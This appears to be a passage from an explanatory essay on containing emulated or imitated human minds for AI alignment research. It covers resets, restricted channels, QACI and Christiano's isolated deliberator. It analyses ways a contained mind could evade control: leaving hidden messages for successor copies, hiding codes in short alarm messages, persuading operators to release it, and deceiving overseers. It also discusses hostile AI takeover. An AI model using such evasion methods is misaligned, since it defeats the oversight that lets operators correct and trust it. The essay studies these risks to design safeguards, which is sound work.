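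Drift could also come from how developers build the emulation. If they cannot measure how a real brain learns, they may fill the gaps with components trained by machine learning to perform well. The emulation might behave just like the original person for a few minutes, then slowly diverge from that person's behavior as it learns by rules that are not quite human.

Operators might also change an emulation's values deliberately. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that they could shape its motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Drugs already have a limited effect on people's motivation, and in software operators could reach every part of the brain and control experiments more easily. Bostrom meant this as a way to give emulations better motives, but it could also give them worse ones. No known drug changes one motive without affecting others, so a dose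 that made the mathematician content with her office might also make her less inclined to report a problem. Even well-meaning operators would have to repeat their tests after every adjustment, because the earlier results would come from a different mind.

An emulation that could edit its own software could change its values without its operators' involvement. It would have some protection at first, since a mind that cares about its values has a reason to refuse edits that would change them. But it has to foresee the change, and the end-of-history studies suggest that people are poor at predicting how their values will change. Also, only the current version approves each edit, so small changes can add up. Suppose each edit leaves the new version's values correlated at 0.99 with the last version's, and the changes are unrelated to one another. After 100 edits, the correlation with the original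 values is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The first version might have refused that outcome, even though each version thought the change it accepted was trivial.

### A hundred years in one

A mind running at 100 times human speed lives through 100 subjective years in one calendar year. If its values were as stable as human values appear to be, with a correlation of 0.98 from each year to the next, the correlation after 100 years would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13. The operators could then predict almost nothing about the mind's values at the end of the year from its values at the start. At five times human speed, which early emulations might reach, a calendar year would bring only five subjective years of change, and the correlation would be 0.90.

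The long-run result depends heavily on the annual figure. *Beyond stability* (1992) quotes James Conley's estimates from 60 longitudinal studies, which range from 0.995 for intelligence to 0.93 for people's opinion of themselves and their lives.

| Annual stability | Human measure | After 5 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | Intelligence | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 0.988 | Religious values | 0.94 | 0.30 |
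| 0.98 | Extraversion and neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.961 | Social values | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.93 | Self-opinion | 0.70 | Under 0.001 |

No data support any number in the last column. The calculation assumes that change continues at a constant rate and that everything about a person can eventually change. Replication Index describes evidence against this. In a study that followed students from the start of university to age 40, the correlation was 0.68 over the university years and 0.62 from then on. Under the constant-rate model, the correlation over the whole period should have been the product of the two, 0.42, but it was 0.55. Part of personality apparently does not change. The review cites an estimate that this part accounts for more than half of the differences between people. If so, the correlation could never fall below about 0.5, however long people lived.

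The 50-year study does not settle whether the correlation keeps falling or levels off at a floor. A constant yearly stability of 0.98 predicts a correlation of 0.36 after 50 years, close to the 0.31 that Damian and colleagues found. Their result is below the proposed floor of 0.5, but their participants were adolescents at the start. They also cite an earlier model that predicted a floor of about 0.20 before correction for measurement error, which is close to their own uncorrected figure of 0.23. The two kinds of model differ most over spans longer than a human life, for which there are no data.

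Even a reliable figure for 100 years would be a poor measure of danger. A low correlation means that people's rankings relative to one another changed, but everyone in these studies stayed within the ordinary range of human values, and an emulation might not. The stable part of its values might also depend on things it lacks, such as a body or lifelong friends.

The figures are more useful for short periods. At 0.98 a year, the correlation would be about 0.9997 after the mathematician's five days from Monday to Friday, so ordinary human change is negligible over a working week. This supports using short runs, but it covers only gradual change, because an average over thousands of people cannot show how often someone changes her mind about something important in a single afternoon.

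## Resetting the mind to a saved state

The mathematician's ordinary changes over a week stay negligible only if the next week starts from the same saved state. Ensuring this takes more than restarting a program.

1. The operators choose one state of her mind, test copies of it and store the file in several places.
2. They start a copy in a simulated office that is also in its original condition, apart from the folder of notes.
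3. They give her a task that she can finish, or bring to a sensible stopping point, within the run.
4. They collect her results and notes, and hold them until somebody has read them.
5. They end the copy and erase the office, including every file she could have written to.
6. They check that the stored file still matches the one they tested, then start a new copy from it.

Erasing the office matters because a copy could otherwise leave her successor a message in a desk drawer that the operators never open. Storing the file is the easy part. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of how institutions might preserve their values, points out that error-correcting codes can protect data from random damage over millions of years. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the majority version. At the prices given earlier, storing three copies of her mind for a month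 would cost about as much as running it for six hours.

### Restarting for output and for safety

The first use Shulman gives for restarts in his 2010 paper is raising output. People work unevenly because they get tired, distracted or bored. Operators could save an emulation at regular intervals, find the saved state from when it was working best, and start a copy from that state for each short job, deleting the copy when the job was done. He suggests that this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The studies he cites, on long medical shifts and short breaks from computer work, support the claim that people work unevenly but don't establish the size of the gain.

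By rough arithmetic, a gain of that size is possible. An emulation who keeps human hours works about eight hours in 24. If her average hour is two-thirds as productive as her best one, she does the equivalent of a little over five peak hours of work a day. One-hour copies, started one after another from her best state, would do 24 peak hours of work a day, or four and a half times as much.

The same deletions also keep values from changing. Shulman imagines "superorganisms", groups of related emulations in which each member will sacrifice itself for the group's aims. Members could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences made their values diverge.

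The two purposes may call for different saved states. A mathematician deep in a proof gets a lot done, but she may be slow to notice that something is wrong with her instructions. Operators who switch to her most productive state have to test it rather than rely on results from the calmer Monday state.

### Keeping the skill and what came with it

Few research problems take less than an hour. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests letting the emulation learn what she needs, taking a snapshot, and starting each short run from it. If the mathematician spent eight weeks on a new kind of equation, the snapshot would keep both her tacit knowledge and any change in her values.

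If a mind kept its values in a separate part of the file, the operators could save the new skill and restore the old values. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), his reply to the paper, Robin Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures values in roughly this way, as a small file that never changes, and doubts that large minds can be divided so neatly. *AGI and Lock-in* takes a similar view of people, whose values seem to be spread across many habits of thought and intuitions. Learning changes these, so it may change the values too.

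The way operators choose a snapshot could make this worse. Shulman proposes training thousands or millions of copies by different methods and building the next generation from those that perform best. Suppose 1,000 copies take the course in the new equations and ten of them learn to skip time-consuming checks. If skipping checks is the quickest route to a high score, the top performer will probably be one of those ten. Shulman similarly warns that competition might force groups to adopt changes that raise output at the risk of insanity or altered values.

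*AGI and Lock-in* suggests the more cautious approach of looking for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the required skill. The operators could train twenty copies on different courses and set a passing grade. Of the copies that passed, they would keep the one whose decisions on unrelated matters differed least from the untrained copy's. They would lose some skill by not choosing the highest scorer.

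### A schedule for one year

Suppose the operators train a copy from the Monday state for eight weeks, take a snapshot and test it. They then start fifty runs from that snapshot, each lasting one week. After the fiftieth run, they discard the snapshot, go back to the Monday state and train a new copy on an improved course. No copy is more than nine weeks of experience away from the original, however long the project continues.

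The table compares this with two alternatives over ten years of such work. The correlations assume the human rate of 0.98 a year.

| Schedule | Longest time away from the Monday state | Correlation with its values | Running time spent on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train again from the Monday state before every run | 9 weeks | 0.997 | 11% |
| One-week runs from a trained snapshot, rebuilt after 50 runs | 9 weeks | 0.997 | 86% |
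| New snapshot every Friday, no resets | About 10 years | 0.82 | 98% |

The trained snapshot gives almost eight times as much working time as retraining before every run, with the same average drift, but it concentrates the risk in one training course. If one course in fifty leaves the copy with worse values, retraining before every run means that about one week's work in fifty comes from a bad copy, while sharing a snapshot creates a 2% chance that all fifty weeks' work comes from one.

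Testing costs more than training. At the forum essay's prices, the eight-week course costs about $32 million, and 3,000 one-hour trials of the new snapshot would add $120 million. The operators will be tempted to keep an old snapshot for years, or to save on training by starting the next course from it. If they start each course from the last snapshot, they never go back to the Monday state, and drift accumulates from course to course.

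Another objection, from Hanson, is that relying on brief copies of a single version would greatly reduce innovation. Copies who adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than a specialist. The operators can partly address this by keeping a separate snapshot for each specialty, all trained from the Monday state. Hanson expects workers in a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation. Each specialist would still need her own tests and could share her discoveries with the others only in writing.

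### Waking on the same morning

Resets have a counterpart for imitated people, although there is no file of a mind to restore. Suppose the operators want ten years of work from a living researcher. They could ask a learning system to predict what she will have written ten years from now, but it would also have to predict the world she will live in. If a hostile AI is likely to have taken over by then, an accurate prediction may consist of whatever that AI would put in her files, and the operators would then be reading the AI's output instead of hers.

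The groundhog day loop avoids predicting the distant future by predicting the same week, starting today, over and over. In each round, the researcher wakes on the same morning with a written record of the earlier rounds but no memory of them. After 520 rounds, she has done ten years of work, all within the same predicted week. Because the real researcher is still available, the operators can occasionally ask her a question from the loop and check the prediction against her answer.

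A hostile AI could still appear within the repeated week. If the chance is 1% a year, it is about 0.02% for any one week. Every round begins from the same state of the world, so if nobody is close to launching such a system when the week starts, it should not appear in any round, and the risk for the whole series stays near 0.02%. If the rounds were independent, 520 of them would carry the same total risk as ten consecutive years, just under 10%. The loop also leaves out the later years, when a takeover may be more likely.

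Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organisation, describes a more elaborate loop, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. Carado's post *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (5 May 2023) names QACI as Orthogonal's best candidate for a goal that a powerful AI could safely pursue.

The interval is about a week in the life of a real person. At the start her computer stores a large block of random data, the "question", and at the end she stores a reply. The random data lets an AI identify that computer, at that moment, in its model of the universe. The AI must then estimate what she would have replied if the block had contained a different text, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. It aims to choose the action that scores highest under the reply it estimates.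 The real week is over before the AI starts, so it cannot get an easier scoring rule by manipulating her.

She doesn't have to finish in one imagined week. Her reply can be a mathematical expression that includes a new question to herself, and the week then begins again with her new text in the block. Leake describes this as a sort of time-loop in which she passes herself notes. An accident in any one week could break the chain, so she can put the same question to several versions of herself. If each week had a one-in-1,000 chance of being lost, a single chain of 10,000 weeks would almost certainly break. With three independent versions of each week, the chance of losing all three versions of any week in the chain is about one in 100,000.

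Leake and Julia Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, add safeguards against forged replies. A valid reply carries a signature that should require too much computation for the AI to produce. The search also favours matching replies close in time to the question, to avoid selecting one planted by a later AI.

Unlike a sealed office, QACI starts from what is in effect the whole world on one particular morning, so anything that might happen that week can enter the run. Leake lists the possible launch of a hostile superintelligence during that week as an open problem. The plan also needs an AI that faithfully pursues a mathematically defined goal, which Leake treats as a separate and difficult problem. The person must also stay sane after realising that she may exist only as a hypothesis in an AI's calculation. One of the dialogue's characters responds with the untested claim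 that some people, herself included, understand this well enough to act correctly anyway.

### What a reset leaves behind

A reset restores any fault in the saved state, and it doesn't prevent mistakes that every copy is prone to make. Suppose that each week the mathematician has a 30% chance of coming up, on her own, with a persuasive argument for deceiving the operators. Each Friday's reset erases the argument, but over fifty weeks about fifteen copies will arrive at it. A fresh copy is also a poor reviewer of an earlier copy's proof, because she tends to overlook the same gap.

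*AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority votes among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. This works when drift is effectively random. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of judging badly, the chance that a majority will judge badly is about 0.03%. But if all the copies hear the same misleading argument and it persuades them, they will all vote the wrong way.

A reset also cannot recall anything that has left the office. If a copy sent out a flawed program on Wednesday and someone installed it, the program is still running on Monday. Resets don't erase the operators' memories either. By the end of the year they have known the mathematician for fifty weeks, but she remembers only a few days with them. If each copy makes the same appeal for an internet connection once, the operators have to refuse it fifty times. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting testers as well,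 since they can drift when they meet the same information as the mind they are testing, but this is possible only if the testers are software.

### Falling behind the world

The Monday state is never updated, so the mathematician has more to catch up on after each reset. If each month of progress in her field takes an hour to read about, then after a year she spends twelve of her forty working hours reading, and after forty months the reading fills the whole week. She will also miss personal news. If her father dies in the second year, the operators must either hide it from every later copy or tell each one on Monday morning, and the tests did not cover how she behaves just after hearing such news.

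*AGI and Lock-in* considers an institution that stores its original values as a mind and starts a fresh copy whenever it needs a judgement. The more the world has changed, the more the copy must learn first, and the briefing may affect its judgement. A shorter briefing saves time but gives more influence to whoever writes it. The proposed remedy is to give several copies the evidence and arguments in different orders, then let them discuss one another's conclusions. This costs more than running one copy, but if the conclusions depend on the order, the operators have reason to distrust them.

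According to the same analysis, systems cannot work competently in a changing world if all of them are constantly reset, so it combines experienced workers with more recently reset supervisors. One copy of the mathematician might keep up with her field for a year while copies from the Monday state approve each of her results. The supervisors would not follow every step and would probably miss a subtle error in a new branch of mathematics. The analysis claims only that they could prevent catastrophic actions.

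Eventually the operators will want a newer saved state. They cannot scan the mathematician again, because the first scan killed her. They can only educate a copy and take another snapshot, which brings back the problem of drift. Operators of an imitated person can update more easily, by moving the starting date forward while the real researcher is still alive. The predictions will then reflect her changes of mind as well as what she has learned about the world.

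### Too much stability

Resets preserve bad values as reliably as good ones. John Newton worked in the slave trade as a young man and later opposed it. An emulation repeatedly reset to a saved state of his younger mind might have kept defending the trade.

Shulman suggests that a government could fill its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one saved state, replacing each after a short period of work so that none drifted from the official ideology. There might even be a copy to watch each of the other residents. He notes that these copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarianism.

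He also describes how resets could help to keep the peace. Two governments that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will admit inspectors who might carry its secrets home. They instead send joint teams of emulations from both sides. The teams run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and every member can inspect what they see and hear. Each member can independently raise an alarm, but only in short messages that everyone can read. After the inspection, both sides restore the emulations to saved states, which erases the secrets they learned.

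Shulman is too optimistic in expecting the short messages to prevent codes. Four letters allow 456,976 combinations, enough to identify one missile site among thousands if two conspirators agreed on a code beforehand. A government that secretly copied its monitor just before the reset would get everything she knew, so the scheme depends at least as much on joint control of the computers as on the reset.

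*AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would let a dominant institution pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It defines "lock-in" as the point after which some important, previously uncertain feature of the long-term future has far fewer possible outcomes. Regimes have often changed when a leader died or the army stopped obeying. But software need not age, and soldiers restarted from a loyal state would have little time to change their minds. If an idea kept unsettling the copies, the institution could shield them from it, or even ban the kind of philosophy that produced it.

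This is a claim about what is feasible, and the analysis admits that it cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. It also deals mainly with newly designed AI, which its authors expect to arrive before emulations and to be easier to control. Copies of a person might conflict because each cares about her own happiness. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson observes that organisms and firms achieve much more agreement on values than nations do, and he sees no particular reason for copying to change this at the largest scales.

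Early emulations would be too expensive for mass surveillance. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022 chips with roughly a brain's computing power rented for about $10 an hour. The forum essay's estimate for an emulation is 4,000 times higher, or about $40,000 an hour. One watcher for each resident of a country of ten million would then cost $400 billion an hour. A tyranny of this kind would need far cheaper emulations or another kind of AI.

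*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that some stability may be necessary to protect basic rights. It suggests that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For emulated officials, this would mean giving the power to retire the saved state to someone outside the system whom the officials cannot reset or replace.

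## Limiting what the mind sees and sends

A reset erases what a copy has learned but not what she has already sent out, so operators also have to limit what enters and leaves the mathematician's office. They cannot close it completely. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's paper on machine intelligence, explains that a mind sealed in a virtual world is useful only if some information comes out. A machine that can communicate might also work out human psychology from inside that world and persuade someone to release it. An emulated person would find this easier because she already knows how people think.

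### Six channels

Operators can narrow six channels, and each restriction rules out some useful work.

| Channel | How operators narrow it | Danger this reduces | Work this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Set one well-defined problem | Open-ended reflection that changes her values | Choosing problems, advising on aims |
| The library | Supply a fixed collection that people have vetted | Corrupting ideas | Wide searches across fields |
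| News | Delay it or leave it out | Outsiders' attempts to influence her | Forecasts, advice on current events |
| Other minds | Allow only notes that people have read | Collusion, corruption that spreads | Quick criticism, teamwork |
| Tools | Allow simple programs and little computing time | Programs that she cannot control | Large simulations, training AI systems |
| The answer | Require a fixed format | Persuasion, harmful software | Explanations, unexpected findings |

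The choice of question matters because some tasks lead a copy to reconsider her values. One participant in an online discussion of value drift contrasted two requests. An operator could give ten copies of a person a week each to prove or refute ten theorems, or could ask what a copy would decide after thinking about morality for ten thousand years. The second task consists of reconsidering what she cares about, which the first doesn't require. But a copy given a narrow question has no way to say that it is the wrong one, so she may prove a theorem that has no bearing on the operators' real problem.

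A fixed library limits what the emulated mind can send as well as what she can read, because a live search engine would receive everything she typed. It also gives power to whoever picks the books. If the operators leave out critics of their own approach to AI safety, she may endorse that approach only because she has read nothing against it.

Tools can be dangerous even if no outsider interferes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One is that the agent's parts can work against each other. If the mathematician writes a proof-search program and lets it rewrite itself, she may end up relying on something whose aims she doesn't know. Limiting her computing time makes this less likely. However, an alignment researcher who cannot train AI systems or experiment on them can do little except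 theory, which removes much of the reason for emulating one.

### Christiano's isolated deliberator

The most complete isolation in the literature is a thought experiment in Christiano's (2012) *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which tries to specify a precise goal for a powerful AI without first settling what people should value. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out what is valuable. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

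The definition has four parts, which Christiano and his readers went over in a 2012 forum discussion, *formalizing value extrapolation*.

1. A mathematical description of one person's brain, based on brain-imaging data.
2. A description of an ideal computer with no limit on its speed or memory, which the person can use.
3. The result of letting this person think for as long as she needs, which may be centuries. In Christiano's version, her final output is a single number.
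4. An AI whose goal is to make that number as high as possible.

The person's number can control the AI because she may use her computer to work out what the AI would do, and give a high number only if she approves. Nobody has to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, compares the goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The AI would instead reason about the likely result, and might conclude early on that the person would disapprove of torture.

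A participant in the forum discussion doubted that the AI could conclude even this. Suppose the definition contained only a scrambled code calculated from the brain data, plus an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. The goal would be as precise as before, but in practice the AI could not learn anything about torture from it. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI unable to work this out itself could borrow people's existing understanding of one another, or ask them. The participant objected that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, which might take more computing power than it had at the start, and doubted that people could answer its questions, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. Borrowing is more plausible now than in 2012, since language models learn a great deal about human judgements from text, but the AI would still have to connect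 what it learned to the particular brain in the definition.

Isolation protects the person from the AI. If the AI could reach her, it could get a high number by tricking her into choosing one that was easy to raise, which would be easier than behaving well. She therefore receives no messages from it. One participant called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", since containment usually protects the world from the mind inside.

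Blocking messages is not enough if she runs a detailed model of the AI to judge it, because the model could influence her just as the original would. Christiano and others expected her to run such a model only once she understood enough to do it safely, but she would have to decide for herself when she had reached that point. Isolating her also does not protect anyone else. Some participants worried that the AI might seize vast computing resources to work out her answer, and do great harm before it learned that she would have objected.

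### What can go wrong with nobody interfering

Suppose the person in the thought experiment is the mathematician, who wakes up alone with an unlimited computer. Christiano expected that early on she would make herself a very pleasant place to work and find company, perhaps by creating emulations of herself or other people. She might even simulate whole worlds like Earth and take companions from them. One reader replied that she would then have to organise a society and keep both its values and her own from drifting, which is far too much for one person. Another pointed out that simulated worlds might contain terrible suffering, so a decent person would refuse to create them.

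Her early choices would also shape her later ones. If she started with one cheerful companion who agreed with her, the two of them would design the next one. Someone in the discussion compared building one's own surroundings from nothing to taking an untested psychedelic drug. She could put off the problem indefinitely in favour of pleasure, or use the computer to stimulate her feelings of reward directly, and nobody would interrupt her.

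Another reader imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years, such a prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power makes the emulated person's situation quite different from a prisoner's. That power would probably relieve her boredom, but it also creates the temptations and lets her build a dangerous AI.

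She could also change her values by reasoning correctly. No real computer is unlimited, so she would realise that her situation was hypothetical. Christiano said that making this discovery himself would change his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. If she came to care more about the people inside with her than about those outside, she might direct the AI to serve the people inside. Better isolation could not prevent this, because the change would come from her own reasoning.

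*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that whoever writes the definition makes moral choices that look technical. Hunger, for instance, makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry may be part of why people sympathise with others who suffer. The essay adds that nobody has good intuitions about how long the person should think, even though this might determine what she concludes. And if her conclusions are slightly wrong, an AI that pursues them as hard as it can may produce a world very different from the one she should have asked for.

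With a real emulation, operators could test this sensitivity on a small scale, though not over centuries of thought. They could run the mathematician for a week with hunger and a week without, and see whether she reached the same moral conclusions.

Another forum post from 2012, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects to leaving all the hard work to uploads. It proposes using neuroscience to find out how people actually make decisions, then improving that decision procedure by its own standards. Christiano argued that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to somebody with more time. Delegation makes sense only if the person inside is better placed to think than the people outside, who have less time but do have colleagues, critics and ordinary lives.

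Christiano later moved towards a version in which real people deliberate in the real world while an AI keeps them safe. He expected this to be safer and easier to build, but it gives up the isolation, so people would have to trust the AI not to interfere with their thinking.

### A virtual town

One proposal from the online discussion of value drift deals with loneliness by moving a whole research group into a virtual town. In the scenario, the team has a one-week lead over every rival project but needs about five years to think through a problem in moral philosophy. The town, an AI-made copy of a pleasant one, has running water and full shops without any workers. At least 30 people live there, and ideally a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families. The proposer thought a stay of a few years would probably be safe, but that any stay long compared with a human lifetime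 would be dangerous.

The town would be a much better place to think than an empty room. The residents would have company and leisure, and after five years at the human rate of change, their values would still correlate at about 0.90 with their original ones. But the plan needs an AI that can fill in thousands of details of daily life without using any of them to manipulate the residents. The proposer did not think this requirement was especially demanding, but it would be hard to verify that the AI met it, since the AI would control everything the residents saw.

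Fitting five years into a week means running at about 260 times human speed, while early emulations might manage five times. At the forum essay's price of $40,000 per hour of an emulation's life, running 30 residents for those five years would cost about $53 billion. If the residents were emulations rather than imitations of people, the friends and families would also have to die, because known scanning methods kill the person scanned.

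Another participant in the discussion raised a problem that applies to any such group. Before it starts, someone outside has to decide who belongs to it, how members may interact, how they settle on an answer when they disagree, and when they may change these rules. If these initial choices are bad, harmful social dynamics may set in before the group can correct them. Making the rules the group's first topic would not remove the problem, because members would still discuss them under the rules they had been given.

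Suppose the town has 30 residents and changing a rule takes a two-thirds vote. Then 11 people who benefit from a bad rule can keep it for the full five years. If a simple majority is enough, 16 people can rewrite every rule, including the one about who may vote. The founders have to choose between these risks before they have seen the group at work.

The operators could test several sets of rules by running the town for a month under each, resetting it between runs, and then choose the rules under which residents still changed their minds and criticised one another. This would reveal quick failures, such as bullying, but not a faction that took three years to form. The operators could check on the town every few months and step in, but this would influence its conclusions, which isolation was meant to prevent.

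The same discussion compared confining emulated researchers to locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years. Everybody would see the flaws in the house plan at once, yet people more readily accept a similar plan when it involves a simulation. Virtual surroundings could well be stranger than the house, and the simulation's residents would also know that other people could alter their moods and tiredness.

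### Predictions that contain a hostile AI

An emulation receives only the inputs its operators give it. An imitated person, by contrast, comes from a learning system's prediction about the world. If the system predicts that a hostile AI will take over, its prediction of the person's later work may actually be a prediction of that AI's work, as in the ten-year request described earlier. This can happen even if the learning system has no hostile aims.

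*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use such systems safely, points out that this can happen even if the training data contain no example of a hostile superintelligence, because the system only has to infer that one is likely. Limiting the system to human ability would not be enough either, because a human researcher doing his best to act exactly like a hostile superintelligence could not be trusted.

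A fixed start date in the present, as in the repeated week, reduces this risk by leaving out the later years. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that some risk remains, because a request for something extremely improbable can make the AI a likely source again. If a complete solution to AI alignment appeared today, the most likely explanation might be that a hostile superintelligence already existed and had written it.

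Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the system thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that such an AI secretly exists this week. The mathematician has one chance in a million of writing a convincing complete solution by Friday, while a hidden AI would have one chance in ten of producing one under her name. The probability that the AI exists, given that the solution appears, is

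(0.0001 × 0.1) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91.

She would make an ordinary week's progress about as often in either case, so if the operators ask for that instead, the probability stays close to one in 10,000. Asking for many modest steps is therefore safer than asking for one miraculous result.

The folder of notes complicates this, because ten years of excellent notes appearing on her desk on a Monday morning would also be improbable. A system that treated the notes as evidence might infer that something powerful had written them. The operators need the system to predict what she would do if they placed the folder there themselves and nothing else changed. They would have to confirm that it was making this prediction, and they might not be able to do so from its output alone.

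### Answers that can be checked

A shorter answer gives a mind less room to persuade or mislead, but it is not necessarily easier to verify. The single number in Christiano's scheme is about as short as an answer can be, but nobody could check it without repeating centuries of thought. A computer can check every line of a proof, even one that fills thousands of pages.

| Format | What a check can establish | What remains unverified |
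|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Particular facts and steps of argument | Omissions, emphasis, the effect on the reader |
| Short public message | Any claims that outsiders can test for themselves | Reasons that did not fit |
| Machine-checkable proof | That the theorem follows from the stated assumptions | Whether it is the theorem the operators needed |
| Single number | That it has the right form | Whether it is correct |

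Free prose lets the mathematician explain an idea, admit doubt or say that the question was badly put. Checking that prose takes a lot of expert time, and the experts have to expose themselves to her arguments to judge them. Even if they confirm that every fact she states is true, they may not notice that she left one out.

If an emulated person can send only short public messages, she cannot tell different operators different things. Readers who have never dealt with her, and so have no relationship that might bias them, can check the messages for mistakes. The length limit restricts what she can convey, though people dispute whether even a single page is harmless. The limit also prevents her from giving her full reasons. If she writes that a safety method will fail, engineers can test the method, but they may have to rediscover her argument to learn why it fails.

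The operators can state a theorem and have the emulated person write a machine-checkable proof of it in a formal language. A small program then accepts or rejects each step. Nobody has to read her text, so the operators need to learn only whether the proof passed. They still rely on the checking program and on having stated the right theorem. For example, a proof that a robot arm never moves faster than two metres a second does not show that this speed is safe.

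Operators can also release an answer in stages. One suggestion from the discussion of value drift is to run several copies from slightly different starting conditions, for periods ranging from a week to thousands of years, and to reveal how much their answers agree before revealing the answers themselves. If ten copies give ten different answers, the operators can discard them all unread. Agreement would be less informative, because copies of one mathematician share her blind spots.

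Much of mathematics and some of computer security can be stated as theorems. But Christiano's deliberator is supposed to work out what a powerful AI should value, and that question can't be stated as a theorem because any formal statement of it would already assume much of the answer. To get her help with questions like that, the operators have to read her prose.

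## What written records can and cannot pass on

Each Monday's copy of the mathematician relies on the mathematician's prose, as the operators do. Unless the operators start from a snapshot, the copy learns about the earlier weeks only from the folder. A theorem is easy to write down, but a feel for which approaches will fail may be impossible to record. The value of a long series of resets therefore depends on how much of a researcher's learning can be put in writing.

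### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea that scientists have tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, as the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) notes. Polanyi summarized it by saying that people know more than they can tell. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because a good rider cannot write instructions that would keep a beginner upright.

Two other sociologists, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, define tacit knowledge more carefully, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The distinction is important for an archive. The mathematician can add unwritten knowledge to the folder as soon as she realises that it matters, but only if it can be put into writing; otherwise every reset destroys it.

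Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge could be written down, but people leave it out because they want to keep it secret or don't realise the reader lacks it. Somatic knowledge, such as the cyclist's balance, is in the body and brain. Collective knowledge belongs to a whole society. In his review of the 2010 book where Collins set this out, Keith Taber explains that Collins sees individuals as living off this shared knowledge like parasites.

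A mathematician's sense of which results her colleagues would find interesting depends partly on tastes they share. A scan would capture that sense as it was on the day of the scan, but her colleagues' tastes would keep changing, and a contained emulation of her could not learn the new ones by talking to them.

### A laser that would not work

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). A laboratory in Quebec built the first TEA laser, a type of gas laser, and other laboratories then tried to copy it. Collins traced who had learned from whom and whose laser worked. He first heard of Polanyi's idea from a referee after he had written the paper, so he had not set out to test it.

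No laboratory built a working laser using only written sources, or when its informant was a go-between who had never built one. Scientists could still fail even when they talked to someone who had.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one reason why lasers built from a circuit diagram did not work. The laser needed a very short lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. People working from a diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long.

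Collins's explanation takes only a few sentences, so a better article could have included it. The study is therefore good evidence that the articles of the time left out something essential, but weaker evidence that no article could have supplied it. It also observed only a few laboratories, without a comparison group, and the laboratories with good contacts may have had other advantages.

The go-betweens are a more serious problem for the mathematician. Suppose she works out a delicate technique in week 3 and describes it in the folder. The week 4 copy doesn't need the technique, so it shortens the note. By week 10, the copy reading the folder is learning the technique from a copy that has never used it.

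A written record can also include a detail without enough explanation for readers to reproduce it. An editorial in Nature describes Western physicists who tried for years to match a Russian group's measurements of sapphire cylinders hung from fine threads. One of the Russian papers mentioned that the threads had a fatty film. The Western group tried various lubricants before learning that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Collins, who studied the same case, attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

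### Bombs and a forgotten material

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on knowledge embodied in people. They drew on the history of how the weapons developed and spread, and on designers' recollections. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. As The Independent put the argument, anyone who wanted them again would have to go through something like the original invention instead of following a recipe.

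An American experiment from the 1960s suggests that written records can pass on a great deal. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information. They needed about three person-years of work between 1964 and 1967, and weapons experts at the laboratory apparently judged the design credible. But the physicists never had to build or test it, and a design on paper may not reveal practical mistakes, such as a wrong electrical lead in a laser.

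History alone cannot show how much the missing skill matters, because a country that fails to build a bomb may have lacked something else. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and money.

Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads, including the W76, is often cited as proof that a country can lose the knowledge of how to make something. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the effort to make it again. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The first refurbished W76 came a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

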